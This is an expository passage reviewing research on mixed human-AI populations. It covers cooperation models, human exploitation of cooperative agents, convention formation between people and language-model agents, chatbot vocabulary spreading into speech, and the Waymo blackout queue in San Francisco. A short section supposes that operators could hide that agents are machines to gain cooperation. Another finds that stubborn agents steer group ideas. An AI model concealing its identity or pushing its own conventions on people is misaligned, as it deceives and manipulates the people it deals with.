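The share of Samaritans this takes follows from comparing two flows. Suppose nearly all humans cooperate and a small fraction ε exploit others. Write g for β(T − R). An exploiter who looks around sees almost only cooperators and copies one with probability 1/(1 + e^g). A cooperator picks an exploiter with probability (1 − p)ε, because no AI agent is one, and copies that exploiter with probability e^g/(1 + e^g). Exploitation dies out if more people leave it than join it:

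ε/(1 + e^g) > (1 − p)ε · e^g/(1 + e^g), which means p > 1 − e^(−g).

The critical share is about 0.39, 0.63 and 0.86 when g is 0.5, 1 and 2. The general formula in the paper gives the same values, but the simplified version printed below it must contain an algebra mistake, because it gives 0.27 when g is 1 and its values fall as selection gets stronger.

Which kind of agent works better depends on the strength of selection, β. With c = 1 and b = 4, Discriminatory agents need to make up a quarter of the population, whatever the value of β. Samaritan agents need a smaller share than that only if β is below about 0.29. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with 100 humans, where Samaritan agents did better under weak selection and Discriminatory agents did better under strong selection. They describe weak selection as a slow-moving society that is wary of change, but it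 could equally describe people who hardly notice which behaviour benefits them more.

### Do people copy machines?

The Samaritan result depends on people copying AI agents. If people copy only other people, exploiters always spread and cooperation disappears at any AI share below 1. The table shows how the critical share changes under two other assumptions.

| g = β(T − R) | People copy AI agents and humans alike | People consider AI agents a tenth as often | People copy AI agents on a coin toss |
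|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The last column helps explain a result in the journal version of the model. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) found more cooperation when people can identify AI agents and disregard how well the agents perform. Disregarding performance here probably means copying the agents without checking whether doing so benefits them, rather than ignoring the agents.

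*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the assumption. In its experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before every choice. Some had human partners, and others had agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, with a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The cooperative agents nearly always cooperated, yet people who knew they were facing machines cooperated with them significantly less than people did with one another.

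People's cooperation correlated most strongly with how much they thought the other participants cooperated. This suggests that people influenced them more than machines did, though a correlation can't prove it. Ten rounds may also be too few for a habit to spread. Still, the result is a poor sign for plans that rely on Samaritan agents to set an example.

### Who should insist on fairness?

Agents can also change which behaviour is rewarded, instead of setting an example. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the model, proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and receivers either accept anything or insist on 50%. The population includes 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers,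 who each copy successful members of the same role, including AI agents.

Under weak selection, a single AI receiver that insists on 50% is enough to make both human groups fair. A single fair AI proposer makes human proposers fair but only some human receivers. These results again depend on people copying AI agents almost regardless of payoff. Strong selection is a harder test, and the table compares the numbers of AI agents that Song and colleagues report for it with the numbers at which fairness starts to yield the higher payoff, if all humans begin by making and accepting low offers.

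| AI agents added | Number needed, as reported | Number at which fairness starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers that always offer 50% | No number works | No number works |
| Receivers that insist on 50% | 58 | 80 |
| Proposers that offer 50% only to receivers who insist on it | 8 | 25 |

Fair proposers don't give people a reason to insist on fair offers, because someone who accepts anything gets their generous offers as well as everyone else's low ones. Strict receivers reduce what a stingy proposer earns. With M of them among 100 people, someone who offers 10% earns 0.9 × 100/(100 + M) on average, which drops below the 0.5 from fair offers when M passes 80. Selective proposers make fair offers only to receivers who insist on them. With M of these agents, someone who insists earns 0.5M/(100 + M) on average, which exceeds the 0.1 from accepting anything when M passes 25.

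With 58 strict receivers, a stingy proposer still earns 0.57, and strong selection should work against fairness, so the reported numbers look too low. The ranking holds either way. Strict receivers have to make up 44% of receivers, while selective proposers have to make up only 20% of proposers.

But a selective proposer has to know what each person will accept, and the model assumes it always does. The proposer also offers only 10% to anyone who doesn't insist on more, so until people learn to be more demanding, it takes advantage of the least demanding ones. That would be hard to defend if they were job applicants, for example.

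### Leaving the effort to the agents

People may also do less because the agents do enough. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled groups of six who face a shared danger, such as a flood. Each member can give up a tenth of their savings. If at least three do, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability r, everyone loses everything. People copy the humans who do best, while the AI agents in a group either all contribute, with a fixed probability q, or none do.

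Suppose three members are people and three are agents, so p = 0.5. The group is safe if the agents contribute, even if no one else does, but otherwise all three people have to contribute. One person's contribution therefore matters only when the agents don't contribute and the other two people do. It is worth making only if r(1 − q) is above 0.1, which at r = 0.9 means the agents contribute less than about 89% of the time.

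In the simulations, people contributed when the risk was high and the agents were unhelpful, and stopped as the agents became more helpful. Groups failed more often in between, where people had already cut back but the agents weren't yet reliable enough. With four agents and two people, the people contributed nothing. Their help could never decide the outcome, because two contributions weren't enough on their own, and when the agents contributed, theirs were enough.

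When the risk is low, few people contribute anyway, so agents that contribute make groups safer without replacing much human effort. Helpful agents can even encourage people to contribute if nearly everyone has to take part. In the 2022 version of the paper, Terrucha and colleagues found that when five of six members had to contribute, adding many cooperative agents made people contribute more, because the target became achievable.

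Terrucha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with real people that gives some support to the main result. Three of the six members of each group were AI agents that had done well in previous groups. These mixed groups avoided disaster no more often than all-human ones, but the people in them ended up with more money on average, as one would expect if people let the agents pay.

Compensation isn't always selfish or harmful. In Ezaki and colleagues' traffic study, people who took the route the agents avoided helped themselves and kept traffic balanced, as long as agents made up no more than half of it. Their choice was useful because an extra car on the emptier road relieves the other road, whereas an extra contribution to a group that is already safe is wasted. A designer therefore has to know what people would have done without the agents before counting the agents' effort as a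 gain.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People exploit AI agents that they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less. People cooperated less only when they stood to gain by it. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents.

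The clearest evidence comes from a trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player choose between splitting the points 70 each or taking 100 and leaving the first player nothing. When people in the United States moved first, 78% trusted an AI partner and 74% trusted a human. When they moved second, they knew the partner had already trusted them, so fear of being cheated can't explain their choices.

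Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated this game and a prisoner's dilemma in Japan. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated.

| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, moving second | United States | 75 | 34 |
| Trust game, moving second | Japan | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49 | 36 |
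| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41 | 42 |

Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. People who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The tendency to exploit machines therefore varies between countries, and an agent that does well in one may need a different policy in another.

The experiments may exaggerate how badly people would treat an agent that works for someone. Participants had no obvious reason to think that a person lost money when the AI did. If an agent negotiates rent or sells a used bicycle, its client bears any loss, and people might behave better if reminded of this.

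### Stepping in front of cautious cars

People have less reason to wait for a self-driving car if it always stops for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the interaction between pedestrians and cars as a game of chicken. Today, a pedestrian waits partly because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. Because automated cars avoid risks, the model predicts that pedestrians could cross in front of them with impunity. This might make city streets better for walking, but it would also slow the cars down and could put people off using them.

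Later evidence partly supports the prediction. In an experiment reported in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, people broke the crossing rules more often in front of automated cars when those cars posed less risk than human-driven ones. Some said they crossed "without hesitation", and one didn't wait for the blue light that showed the car was slowing down. The difference came largely from the lower risk, not the automation, so people would probably behave the same way around a very cautious human driver. The paper also cites a field study that observed such behavior toward self-driving vehicles.

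Not everyone reacts this way. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* describes a study in which the automated cars drove more defensively than the average person. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of them than of human-driven cars, but moderate and defensive drivers were not. Moderate drivers did, however, feel more anxious around the automated cars and more inclined to drive aggressively. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians even said they were more careful around automated cars in all but one of the situations described. They may never have encountered an automated car, so their answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. Still, people who are new to these cars may well behave differently from people who see them every day.

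Cutting in front of automated cars, even in small ways, matters more as those cars become common. Ophelia Deroy, who co-authored the 2021 experiments, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars would end up in their own queues at the roadside if no driver ever let them in.

The share of automated cars, p, also determines how much it matters that pedestrians can tell them from human-driven cars. Suppose a pedestrian who steps out gains 1 if the car stops and loses 9 if it doesn't, because they have to jump back or are hit. Automated cars always stop and human drivers stop half the time. If the cars look alike, the average gain from stepping out is 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Below that, pedestrians have reason to wait for every car because its driver might be human, so they don't exploit the automated ones. Above it,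 they step out in front of every car, including those whose human drivers won't stop. If automated cars carry a visible mark, pedestrians can exploit them even while they are rare, but still have good reason to wait for human drivers. The mark disadvantages passengers of automated cars most while those cars are rare, and improves pedestrians' safety most once they are common.

### Machine habits that spread to people

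People may copy a machine's driving even if they won't copy its generosity. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy and colleagues (2014) put people in a driving simulator beside lines of automated cars that followed one another at intervals of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds. Next to the lines with 0.3-second intervals, people kept shorter gaps and spent more time less than one second behind the car in front.

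A gap that is safe for a machine can be dangerous for a person, who reacts more slowly. As p rises, drivers will see more short gaps and may come to regard them as normal. A lane reserved for automated cars wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since people in the simulator copied the short gaps in lines of cars they weren't driving in. Automated cars may therefore have to keep longer gaps than their own brakes require where many people drive alongside them, and so add less road capacity than they could. But a simulator can't show how long the habit lasts on real roads.

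Automated assistance can also change how people treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues, in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles toward each other over repeated rounds. Automatic braking made people give way more often. Automatic steering avoided collisions for them but kept them from developing the habit of taking turns, and this effect persisted after the experimenters switched it off. Collision counts and journey times alone would not have revealed this. If the steering later fails or a driver changes to an older car, the driver may never have formed the habit they now need.

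### Being recognized or being treated alike

People may treat an agent worse when they recognize it as a machine than when it passes for human. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. The prejudice persisted even after participants had played repeatedly with bots that cooperated. An operator that cared only about results would therefore have a reason to hide that its agents are machines.

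This reason gets weaker as the AI share, p, rises. The American trust-game figures illustrate this if we assume that people who can't tell what their partner is cooperate at the average of the two rates, weighted by p. At p = 0.1, people cooperate with an unlabeled partner 71% of the time, so an AI agent gains 37 percentage points by hiding and humans lose four. At p = 0.9, the rate is 38%, so an agent gains four points by hiding and each human loses 37 because others take them for a machine. In this simple case, hiding doesn't change the overall level of cooperation at any AI share, but moves some of it from people to machines. People therefore gain more from labels as they become the minority.

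The penalty for being recognized also depends on how the agent behaves. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated with fair agents openly labeled as AI about as much as other participants did with humans. The fair persona gave its own interests slightly more weight than the common interest. These agents usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so, mostly to avoid a risky or unequal result. People still rated them more trustworthy than human partners.

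The main results were the same when Wang and colleagues told participants only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The cooperative agents' unconditional kindness may have hurt them more than the label did. The experiment didn't vary promise-breaking separately from the rest of the persona, so it doesn't show that agents should break promises. A safer lesson is that an agent can be open about what it is and still refuse to let people exploit it.

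In some places, the law already restricts when AI systems can hide that they are AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. Since 2019, a narrower California law has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable user might think it is human.

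These laws entitle people to know what they are dealing with, but don't require them to treat it as they would a person. An agent that phones a restaurant in Paris to book a table may have to reveal that it is a machine, and the restaurant may then give the table to someone else. The client would lose the table because the agent was honest, and so would have reason to prefer an agent that deals fairly and keeps its bookings, which gives restaurants a reason to accept the next one.

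## Which side adapts when humans and AI agents form conventions

In many of the experiments described so far, the agents kept to one policy and only the people adjusted. Agents built on language models can adjust too, because they can take into account what earlier partners did. When such agents and people have to settle on a convention, either side can adapt, and the AI share p affects which one does.

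### Forty rounds of describing one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 24 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. The people came from universities in China, and the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can read images. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

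The score came from a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues used the same program to measure how closely the whole group agreed in the last round.

| p | People | Agents | Agreement in the last round | Side that moved further toward the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 0.125 | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Agents, possibly by chance |
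| 0.33 | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 0.75 | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | People |

Compared with the all-human group, agreement was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with twelve. With 18 agents, it was slightly above the all-human level.

To measure which side adapted more, Chen and colleagues averaged the sentences each side wrote in round 1, before anyone had seen a partner's sentence. They then calculated how much closer each member's last sentence was to the other side's round 1 average than that member's first sentence had been. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further toward the people (0.82) than the people moved toward them (0.58), although with so few agents this could be chance. In every group with more agents, people moved significantly further than agents did, even when people still made up two-thirds of the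 group.

The agents had two advantages. They started with similar sentences because they had the same training, and they changed their sentences less from round to round. A person who met several agents in a row read much the same description each time, while people's descriptions varied. Eight agents may have been enough to draw people away from one another's descriptions but too few to get everyone to adopt the agents' own, which would explain the drop in the middle.

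### What the groups agreed on

The groups with three and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A language model rated how strongly each description likened the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. Ratings for how far the descriptions showed the figure doing something were also lower with 18 agents, at zero compared with 0.39.

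As their number grew, the agents influenced the group's words before its ideas. For each word that lasted into the final rounds, Chen and colleagues compared how often agents and people had used it, per head, soon after it first appeared. A score of 50% means the two sides had equal influence per head. With eight agents, the agents' score was 60.7% for words, but for ideas it works out to about 36%. With 18 agents, their score for ideas was 100%.

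People liked the result less as the agents' influence grew. In a questionnaire afterward, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, even though they had ended up writing much the same thing. At low and middle AI shares, people were also less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but that group had only six people.

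### Agents that give way and agents that hold firm

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to keep their own wording. The third group used a smaller, weaker model. The last column shows the agents' score for ideas divided by their score for words.

| Agents, at p = 0.33 | Agreement in the last round | Influence on ideas relative to words |
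|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents gained influence over the group's ideas and left the group more divided. Accommodating agents lost influence without making the group agree significantly more. An operator that wants the group to adopt its agents' descriptions therefore has a reason to make those agents stubborn, though the resulting division also harms the rest of the group.

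The weaker model wrote less consistently from one round to the next, so its agents didn't pull people in any particular direction. People mostly converged among themselves. At a one-third share, these agents did no apparent harm. If agreement really does break down at some AI share, that share must depend on the model.

That is uncertain because, judging by the numbers of participants, each condition appears to have had only one group of 24. The significance tests treat the members of a group as independent, but they kept reading one another's sentences, so one catchy description in an early round could have changed the result for a whole group. All the groups described the same figure. The people also wrote in English, presumably a second language for most of them, and may have borrowed more readily from agents that wrote it fluently. The three regimes are plausible but need to be replicated,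 and the percentages at which they begin are rough.

### One person and one agent

The drop in the middle has some independent support. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing ten tangrams while the partner tried to pick the right one from a grid. Each pair played 50 rounds, so every tangram came up five times.

| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words per description, first and last |
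|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, then 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 58, then 56 |
| One of each | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

People were able to form conventions with other people, and agents with other agents. People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while agents listed its geometric parts. The agents' method was more accurate but took 56 words where people needed six. People would soon tire of descriptions that long, though the length hardly matters to an agent.

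In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the agent didn't take up. When agents described a figure to a person, they were no more likely to repeat wording that had worked than wording that had failed. Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over the game. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. An agent can copy the style of human conventions and still choose comparisons that people wouldn't, perhaps because it sees the figures differently.

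Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues passed statements about whether red meat causes disease around a grid of 25 positions. Each participant chose the neighboring statement that the group would most likely agree with and then rewrote it. After eight rounds, opinions were least divided in the half-human, half-AI grid, with a score of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the all-human grid and an average of 0.36 for the all-AI grids. But the researchers ran the human and mixed grids only once each. Participants also started from existing statements and took a single turn, so they never had to build a convention with partners who saw things differently.

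### How a minority can overturn a convention

Chen and colleagues' groups started without a convention, but often one already exists and a small group wants to replace it. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two players see the same object and each choose a name for it. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't, then each meets a new partner. Nobody is rewarded for group-wide agreement, yet one name usually takes over.

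In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had 194 people play this game online in ten groups of 20 to 30, using a picture of a face. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players ended up using the new name. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference between the new name failing and spreading.

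A quarter can be enough because players see only their own recent partners, not the whole group. Under the payoffs in the delivery example, switching to an equally good convention benefits a player only when more than half of their partners use it. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of about 12 meetings fitted players' behavior well. If a quarter of partners use the new name, about one player in 70 will, by chance, have met it in at least seven of the last 12 meetings. That player switches, which makes the new name slightly more common and similar runs more likely for others.

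A rough calculation shows where this process takes off. Let m be the committed share, x the share of all players using the new name, and F(x) the chance that the new name leads in a player's last 12 meetings, with ties counting as half. Starting from the old convention, the group settles at the lowest x for which

x = m + (1 − m) · F(x).

With m = 0.2, x is about 0.21, so hardly anyone converts. Once m exceeds about 0.24, the only solution is x = 1, and everyone converts. Centola and colleagues' own simulations give a threshold of 24.3% for large groups. The threshold rises when players remember more meetings, because a lucky run is rarer over 100 meetings than over 12. The researchers stress that 25% is not a universal value, and that people attached to a convention would resist more than players with no reason to prefer one name for a face over another.

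A committed minority that fails to change a convention within an hour might succeed within a year. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated committed members who move around a network while everyone else copies the local majority. In many set-ups the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. Real people may not copy their neighbors so mechanically.

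### Tipping points among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game with letters of the alphabet as names. They mostly used groups of 24 agents that remembered their last five meetings. With most of the models, the group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn that letter ranged from 2% to 67%. A single committed agent out of 48 was enough to change the convention of a Llama 3 population, while a Llama 2 population changed only when two-thirds of its agents were committed. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. These models are now old, so the numbers won't apply to current ones, but the range shows that the human figure of 25% can't be assumed for machines.

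The range is wide because groups of agents favor some names over others, even when a single agent shows no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M. An agent with no memory chose each about half the time. After one match it nearly always kept its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched. By the third meeting, when agents had mixed experiences, they chose M about 56% of the time, and this preference grew as they kept meeting.

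Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been reproducing research from their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that agents relying on memorized results would have kept the established letter when a minority challenged it. Memorization also would not explain why different models favor different letters. The objection is a good reason not to use these agents as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for predicting what agents will do, because habits learned from training data still affect their behavior.

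The larger a group of agents, the more its collective preference determines which convention it adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated larger populations using response probabilities taken from four models. In small groups, early chance events could lead agents to settle on either of two words. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations based on two of the models settled on "her" and those based on the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. If each company's agents deal mostly with one another, they could settle firmly on conventions that differ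 from those of other companies' agents.

*Indirect tipping* reports that the size of the committed group needed to change a convention also varies with population size, levelling off once the population is large enough. Even then, it depends on the direction of change and on which alternative the convention faces.

None of these naming games mixed people with agents. Agents that all run one unchanging program resemble a committed group, so an operator whose agents make up about a quarter of a population might be able to replace a convention among people. But Centola and colleagues' confederates passed for ordinary players, and people may resist a convention that they recognize as coming from machines. The nearest test is Chen and colleagues' group in which eight stubborn agents made up a third of the members. The agents shaped the group's ideas but didn't bring it to agreement.

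### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence that people adopt AI conventions comes from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Researchers looked for these words in speech, because a rise in writing could just come from people pasting in a chatbot's text.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed about 825,000 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026). To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they used words that ChatGPT didn't favor and that had previously followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. The rise was smaller in education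 and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but less uniform pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Use of twenty words associated with AI rose by roughly 23% on average, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. But six of the twenty became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise or usage was already changing that way.

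An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can cause such a change, at least in the short run. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

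"Delve" later fell to about 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. The fall began around mid-2024, when the word was becoming known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI made a newer model free to use. People probably dropped the word once they associated it with AI, though later models also used it less. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common, so people seem to adopt AI habits most easily when they don't recognize them. This fits the questionnaire in Chen and colleagues' study, where people resisted descriptions they believed an AI had written.

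The AI share of all conversation was presumably small when "delve" began to spread, but one model was talking to millions of people and favoring the same words with all of them. No human speaker talks individually with that many people. For conventions of this kind, the number of people who talk to the same system may matter more than p.

### Conventions that cannot change gradually

A word can spread slowly because old and new forms can coexist. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of the Spanish adverb for "only", which writers preferred to spell "sólo" for almost a century before returning to "solo" in the 2010s. Readers understand both spellings, so each writer could change at any time.

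Drivers can't change sides of the road this way. If a share s of drivers keep right and the rest keep left, two drivers who meet head-on disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). That is 18% when a tenth have changed and 50% when half have. Drivers are safe when they all keep to the same side, but any gradual switch from one side to the other causes crashes along the way. A committed quarter of drivers wouldn't convert the rest, because most of that quarter would soon be injured in crashes.

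Sweden therefore switched to driving on the right all at once. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although the country's land neighbors drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected a change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and the authorities spent the next four years preparing signs, junctions, buses and the public. They kept most private traffic off the roads in the early hours of September 3, 1967. Shortly before 5 a.m., the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed carefully to the right-hand side and waited until 5 to drive on. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove cautiously, and later returned to their usual level.

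An operator could switch a whole fleet of AI agents overnight, but the people who share the road would still need notice, new signs and a date that everyone believes will hold. An agent can prepare by learning both conventions, but it shouldn't start using the new one before the date, however large the AI share has become. Someone also needs the authority to set the date, and the Swedish voters' objection shows that people can contest that authority.

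Some changes can happen in one place at a time. For example, a city could run one junction without traffic lights, close it to human drivers from an announced date, and leave the lights working everywhere else.

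## Failures that grow with the number of identical agents

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were in the area, all built to handle a dark signal in the same cautious way, and together they helped to jam the streets.

### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and said it was refining them to match its current scale.

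In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the timing. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes the stops for more than 1,500 separate cars.)

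The city's emergency services also had to wait in a phone queue. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

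Waymo called the situation a novel challenge. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". Queueing arithmetic supports his view.

### A queue for human help

Suppose 40 assistants serve a city and each answer takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help after every 40 minutes of driving, so a fleet of 800 cars keeps about 20 assistants busy. In a blackout, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The table shows what happens once the queue has settled, ignoring random variation.

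| Cars in the fleet | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Minutes stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 182 | 18 | 1 |
| 400 | 364 | 36 | 1 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 30 |

The assistants can release 40 cars a minute, and each car then drives for ten minutes, so no more than 400 cars can be moving at once. Once the fleet passes 440 cars, each car the company adds leaves one more standing in the road. A company that had tested its procedure in a blackout with 200 cars would have found nothing wrong.

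The threshold here is 11 cars per assistant. It doesn't depend on the AI share p, since 800 cars could be a tiny part of a city's traffic and still block its main junctions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars in different cities request help at different times, but if 829 cars requested it at once and each answer took a minute, the 70 assistants would need about 12 minutes to answer them all.

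Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often. In the example, doubling the driving time between requests to 20 minutes would let the same 40 assistants support 840 cars, enough to remove the queue for a fleet of 800.

### Rules that depend on fleet size

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, proposed requiring additional permits for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. The queue is a good argument for this, because a small fleet's clean record is little evidence of how a large one will perform. But a limit on total cars would be crude, because the risk depends on how many cars could need help at the same moment and how many people are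 free to answer. San Francisco came closer to addressing this when it asked the state for emergency plans based on fleet size, service area and past performance in emergencies.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's product director said the company could raise the number of assistants as demand grew, but a colleague couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, according to KQED. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, notes that Waymo also declined to give the supervisors its ratio of assistants to cars, although it had published both totals two weeks earlier.

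In April, California adopted new rules for driverless cars. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department can also limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. A bill, SB 1246, would require companies to move an obstructing car within five minutes, or 30 if it needs towing, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It was awaiting a vote in the Assembly in August (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). The utilities regulator has moved more slowly on emergency planning. Its proposed decision of September (Baker, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026) covers exemptions, permits and airports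 but has no section on it.

Waymo's cars kept getting stuck in groups. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July. On November 18, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars caused jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

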